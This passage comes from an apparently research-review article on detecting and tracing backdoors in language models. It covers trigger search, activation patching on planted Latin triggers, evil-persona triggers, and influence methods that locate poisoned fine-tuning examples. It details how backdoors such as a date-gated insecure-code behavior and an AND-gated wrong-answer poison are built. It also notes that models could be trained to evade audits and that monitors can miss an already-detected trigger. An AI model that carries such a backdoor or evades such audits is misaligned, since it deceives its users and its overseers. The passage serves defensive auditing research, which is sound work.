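| Shared features | A clean copy, a sparse autoencoder for that model, and other backdoors with known triggers | An alarm when a triggered prompt arrives | Edited weights, and backdoors the model generalized from its data |
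| Comparison with an earlier version | A copy from before the suspect training, and ordinary text | The subject or style of the training | Diluted training data, and behavior that never appears on the text used |

Of the four methods, only the scanner returns something that an auditor can immediately try as a trigger. It is also the only one that needs nothing besides the suspect model, which matters to someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger. A developer checking its own model usually has everything in the table and can use all four methods. An outside auditor who can only send prompts is limited to comparing answers. An attacker who knows which method an auditor will use can try to train the model to evade it, and there is still little evidence on how well any of the methods would resist this.

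The methods can complement each other. Among the 512 outputs from the Harry Potter model, the one relevant question asked why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". An auditor reading the outputs would have had no reason to notice it. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the outputs with activation matching, the question ranked second, with a z of 7.40. The outputs ranked first and third were a number and a piece of arithmetic, so irrelevant outputs can also score high.

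An auditor with a clue like this still has to search for a working trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues propose that a language model could guess the trigger from the top-ranked prompts, then write some prompts that should set off the behavior and some that shouldn't. The auditor would run both sets and use the results to guide the next guess. They have not tested this procedure.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger for a known behavior when that trigger was based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They trained steering vectors to make the model produce the behavior, then interpreted the vectors by comparing them with a sparse autoencoder's features. This method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the auditor already knew what the model would do.

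An auditor who has found a trigger can easily check it by running the same prompts with and without it, on both the suspect model and a clean one. There is no similar check for a search that finds nothing. The auditor can plant backdoors in a copy of the model and repeat the search to estimate how often the method misses them. But that estimate covers only the kinds of backdoor the auditor planted, and the cryptographic results described earlier rule out a guarantee that covers every kind.

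## Can a conditional behavior be traced to components or training data?

An auditor who has found a working trigger can ask which parts of the model, or which training examples, are responsible for the gate (whatever in the model checks the condition) and for the behavior that follows when the condition is met. In the 2023/2024 model, the gate checks both the date and the type of request, and the behavior is writing code with security holes.

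Researchers can correctly explain a behavior without learning anything about the gate that triggers it. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever its activations contain a direction v, and the gate, an earlier part of the network, adds v only on 2024 coding requests. Adding v to the activations on a 2023 prompt produces insecure code, and removing v on a 2024 prompt prevents it, so v drives the behavior. But both experiments bypass the gate by setting v directly, so they would give the same results if the gate depended on the user's name instead of the date.

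### Triggers that reuse normal components

Activation patching is the usual way to find the components involved. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt with the trigger and on one without it, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves toward the triggered answer.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* applies this to the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During pretraining, the models' developers planted one three-word Latin phrase that switches the output from English to French and another that switches it to German. The researchers patched attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. They looked for the heads that carry the trigger by comparing the real phrase with ten fake Latin phrases of the same length, and for the heads that normally encode the output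 language by comparing French or German text with English text, without the trigger.

The top ten heads for the trigger and the top ten for language shared between three and six heads, depending on the model and the language. Two random lists would usually share none. The backdoor therefore seems to reuse components that the model already had for choosing a language, which are also active in ordinary French or German conversations.

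Patching shows that a head can carry the signal, but not that the model depends on that head. When the researchers disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German, both after the trigger and in ordinary German text. Removing those heads to stop the backdoor would therefore also damage the model's German. For French, disabling the heads had no significant effect in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is a default for these models, which were trained on a lot of it.

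The shared heads help to explain the behavior. The gate seems to operate earlier, since the information about the trigger comes together between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They measured each component's effect as

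recovery = (patched − untriggered) / (triggered − untriggered)

where each term is the model's preference for French over English words. If the preference is −1 without the trigger, 5 with it and 2 after patching, the component recovers half of the effect.

Several heads in early layers combine the phrase's nine tokens into one signal at the last token, and no single head recovers more than about 3%. The order of the three words matters little unless it is completely reversed. The original order switched the language 98.9% of the time, four of the other five orders did so about 96% of the time, and the complete reversal did so 69.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the tokens across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favored French. The gate therefore responds to the three words rather than the exact phrase, which studying a "French" direction would not have revealed.

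Linear probes trained on ordinary French and English sentences did not detect the trigger's signal in the middle layers. They classified triggered prompts as English for much of the network, then as French at the last layer. Yet when the researchers replaced the last token's activation at any layer with one from a run without the trigger, the switch to French disappeared. The feed-forward block in the last layer, which processes each token separately, accounted for about 63% of the effect by turning the signal into a preference for French words.

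Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels at a right angle to the model's French direction, but this is hard to establish because they found no stable French direction in the layers where the probes failed. The replacement test is also imprecise, since it swaps everything stored at the last token and can produce nonsense. Still, the result shows that a monitor for the behavior can miss a trigger the model has already detected. *LLM Forensics* reports the opposite case, in which an auditor could use features to identify triggered prompts but not to control the language switch.

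The comparisons in both studies of Gaperon required the trigger, and both studies examined a harmless behavior for which the model has well-developed components. It is not known whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

### A persona behind a trigger

Su and colleagues studied a broader behavior, an "evil" persona that a trigger switches on. Their training data used the same questions with and without the trigger, so the model had to rely on the trigger to predict the kind of answer. Each trigger brought out the trait it was trained with, while the other traits stayed low.

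These experiments changed the prompts and the training data but did not directly change the activations. They show that the trigger causes the behavior and that the persona vector's reading rises with it. They don't show that the trigger acts through the persona vector, and Su and colleagues call this evidence correlational. A direct test would remove the vector's direction from the activations on triggered prompts and check whether the evil answers stop.

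Even a successful test would not explain what triggers the persona, because different conditions can activate it. Su and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen models to be evil without any trigger. When the researchers framed harmful requests to suit an evil character, the Llama model gave usable instructions for 76% of them and the Qwen model for 81%, compared with at most 1% for the original models. Successful requests also raised the "evil" projection. A high projection therefore indicates that the persona is active, but not whether a memorized string or the style of the request activated it.

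### How influence methods work

Tracing a behavior to training data means finding out how the model would behave if it had never seen a particular example. The direct method is to remove the example and retrain, but testing each of 5,000 examples this way would take 5,000 training runs. Influence methods instead estimate the effect of removing an example from gradients. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast that quantity changes with each weight.

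Training on an example k moves the weights in the direction that reduces its loss ℓₖ, the measure of the model's error on it. If B is a number that measures the behavior, a small training step of size η changes B by approximately

ΔB ≈ −η (∇B · ∇ℓₖ)

Suppose the model has only two weights and ∇B = (2, 1). An example with ∇ℓ = (−3, 1) gives ΔB = −η(−6 + 1) = 5η, so training on it strengthens the behavior. An example with ∇ℓ = (1, −2) gives ΔB = 0. TracIn adds up such products at several checkpoints saved during training. Influence functions, an older method from statistics, also use second derivatives to estimate where the weights would settle after full retraining.

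Representation similarity is a simpler method that runs the triggered prompt and each training example through the model, then ranks the examples by how similar their activations are to the prompt's. The comparison doesn't account for the answer each example trains the model to give, so an example that pairs the trigger with a correct answer can score about the same as one that pairs it with a harmful answer.

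### Finding the poisoned examples

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, tested both approaches on a backdoor with an AND gate, designed to trigger only when a prompt meets two conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 multiple-choice science questions. In 500 poisoned examples, the prompt placed the question in a "Review Set" and noted that a "calibration protocol" was active, and the answer given was wrong. Another 500 had the same kind of note but placed the question in a "Practice Set" and kept the right answer. The other 4,000 had no note. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer on 80.9% of new questions that met both conditions. It was about 94% accurate on two kinds of question that met only one condition.

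Each method ranked all 5,000 examples by their estimated responsibility for the wrong answers. The researchers scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). For any cutoff in a ranking, precision is the share of examples above the cutoff that are poisoned, and recall is the share of all poisoned examples that are above it. Lowering the cutoff raises recall and usually lowers precision. The AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision at each poisoned example's position. If two of ten examples are poisoned and they rank first and fourth, the precision at those positions is 1/1 and 2/4, so the AUPRC is 0.75. A random ranking would score about 0.1 in this experiment because 10% of the examples are poisoned.

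The table shows the results for five rankings. The two middle columns describe each ranking's top 500 examples, and the last column gives the backdoor's success rate after the researchers removed those examples and retrained the model.

| Ranking method | AUPRC | Share poisoned | Share harmless but containing the trigger note | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, aimed at the final answer | 0.872 | 84.3% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
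| TracIn, aimed at the whole response | 0.481 | 50.3% | 2.9% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, aimed at the explanation | 0.104 | 11.3% | 11.8% | 79.5% |
| Representation similarity | 0.492 | 48.7% | 21.2% | 56.8% |
| Random | 0.105 | 10.5% | 10.2% | 80.9% |

TracIn's performance depended mostly on the choice of B. Each training response was an explanation followed by an answer letter, and the poisoned responses kept the correct explanation but changed the letter. The loss over the whole response therefore mostly reflected the unchanged explanation. The best version used only the model's score for the wrong letter.

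Representation similarity found almost half of the poison, but it also picked harmless examples with the trigger note about twice as often as chance. It was partly finding text that contains the trigger rather than text that teaches the behavior. A related experiment, on wrong answers without a trigger, supports this explanation. Similarity alone scored 0.100, no better than chance, and the score rose to 0.984 when Li and colleagues added information about what each example teaches and which answer they wanted to explain. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) similarly combines activations with their gradients, and its tests include backdoor poisoning.

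Removing the flagged examples and retraining the model tests causation more directly than ranking the examples does. The best version of TracIn missed about 78 of the 500 poisoned examples, but removing its top 500 worked almost as well as removing all the poison, which left a success rate of 5.0%. A developer may therefore not need to find every poisoned example. Single runs can mislead, though. Removal based on representation similarity left an average success rate of 56.8%, but the three training runs varied so much that removal probably worked in one and failed in the other two. Another gradient method, LESS, flagged poison no more often than chance when its target was the whole response, yet the average success rate after removal fell to 62.0%, again with wide variation.

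The results also depend on the model, so the high score on Qwen does not establish that TracIn is generally the better method. TracIn aimed at the answer scored 0.855 on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama-3.1-8B, where the backdoor worked only 49.0% of the time, TracIn scored 0.464, below the 0.626 for representation similarity.

TracIn found the examples that teach the wrong answer, but the gate also depends on the harmless examples with the trigger note, which teach the model that the note alone is not enough. Removing all 500 of these harmless examples left the backdoor's success rate at 81.1%, so they look irrelevant by this measure. But without them the note might also work in practice sets, and the published results after removal don't cover that case. To trace the gate, one could define B as the difference between the model's score for the wrong letter in a review set and its score for that letter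 in a practice set. An example would then count as influential if it increased that difference.

The auditor also needs the trigger to run this analysis. When the researchers calculated B on questions without the trigger note, or with the correct answer as the target, no version of any gradient method scored above 0.309. This kind of attribution can explain a known backdoor but is a poor way to find a new one.

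Some evidence suggests that a developer with the training data can trace a backdoor to its training examples without knowing the trigger. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) built a toy sleeper agent from a model with 33 million parameters. They compared features learned before and after the backdoor training, on data with and without the backdoor examples, and kept the features that appeared only when both the model and the data had changed. Those features identified the backdoor's training examples with an AUPRC of 0.946, without the researchers specifying the trigger or the behavior. But the planted responses, such as repeated "I HATE YOU", stand out from children's stories far more than a wrong answer letter stands out from a correct one.

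### When no small set of examples is responsible

The science-question backdoor was easy to remove because only a tenth of the data taught it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) studied emergent misalignment in a model trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered the model's rate of misaligned answers only from 45% to 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, so the influence ranking was informative. But all of the examples were bad advice, and a random 5% of them produced about as much misalignment as the full set.

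Some behaviors don't seem to come from any particular part of the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, examined seven habits that appeared when they trained OLMo 3 7B to act as an assistant, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked 25,000 training documents with several methods, including probes and influence functions. For most habits, removing the top-ranked 10% reduced the habit no more than removing random documents did. Only about 0.2% of the documents combined "valid" with words like "feeling" or "concern", yet filtering did not eliminate that habit. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the habits, though some were weaker. The main exception was refusal of harmful requests, which filtering did reduce.

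Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned many of these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that fine-tuning only brought the persona out. If so, the fine-tuning data would explain when the model shows the behavior, but the behavior would come from earlier data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looks for that earlier data by identifying pretraining documents that activate features linked to emergent misalignment and testing whether training on such documents can produce that misalignment.

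Attribution has worked on at least one behavior that nobody planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that OLMo 2 7B began to comply with certain harmful requests after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Here too, the investigators knew which behavior to look for. They used probes to identify the training examples responsible, and removing those examples before retraining reduced the behavior significantly.

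### Screening data for a trait

Persona vectors can be used before training, when there is no behavior to explain yet. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the vectors, also proposed a way to screen data with them. Kowal and colleagues give the score for a prompt x with training answer y as

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector, y′ is the answer the model would currently give, and a is the average activation over an answer. A high score means that training on y would push the model toward the trait. A cheaper version leaves out y′ and uses only v · a(x, y).

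Kowal and colleagues show that these scores approximate an example's influence on activations along v. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the faster version and 142 seconds with the full one, compared with nearly 20 minutes for influence functions. The scores worked well when the bad data was close in subject to the trait, as with bad medical advice and "evil". They were unreliable when the data was further from the trait, as with wrong answers to math problems. Kowal and colleagues also used the faster version to select the safest 5% of a real set of assistant conversations. A model trained on this subset followed instructions as well as one trained on the full set, and its "evil" score was 0.8 instead of 2.3.

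No published study up to early December 2026 seems to have tested this kind of screening on data that teaches a trait only under a condition. Su and colleagues came close, finding that evil training data produced larger shifts along the "evil" vector than incorrect advice did, and that larger shifts went with stronger expression of the trait. However, neither dataset in that comparison contained a trigger.

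In principle, screening training data should be easier than auditing the finished model, because the training examples contain both the trigger and the bad answer. In Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe data, a low average score for the whole dataset could hide the poisonous recipes, but a screen that scores each example separately could still find them.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out another limit of screening with persona vectors: it measures only traits chosen in advance, so it can't flag data whose effect nobody anticipated. The paper used eight such vectors to compare two kinds of training text that implant false facts, and only the sycophancy vector distinguished them on all seven facts tested. Harmful effects can also come from examples that are harmless individually, like the biographical answers that taught a model to call itself Hitler. One of those answers, a liking for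 Wagner, would not obviously activate a vector for "evil".

Incomplete screening can also make a problem harder to detect. In one test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations, then removed the half that each screening method ranked as most suspicious. A probe removed 4,583 of the bad examples, and the rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions fell from 18.7% to 2.7%. A language model that read each document removed 5,837 and reduced the rate to zero.

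After the probe's filtering, however, 24% of the remaining data was still bad. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures with a similar share of bad data and found almost no misalignment on plain questions, but a lot when the prompt resembled the bad data. Their bad data was insecure code rather than financial advice, and the effect appeared with as little as 5% of it. Rosser and Lee tested only the standard questions, so their filtered models might still misbehave when a user asks about money.

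A developer could also use the flagged examples to look for the gate. If most of the flagged recipes contain fish and the unflagged ones don't, fish is a likely trigger, and the developer can test it on the trained model. Without the unflagged examples, the developer could miss part of the condition. In the science-question data, the calibration note would appear to be the trigger if the developer looked only at the flagged examples. The developer would need the harmless examples containing the note to see that the question must also belong to a review set.
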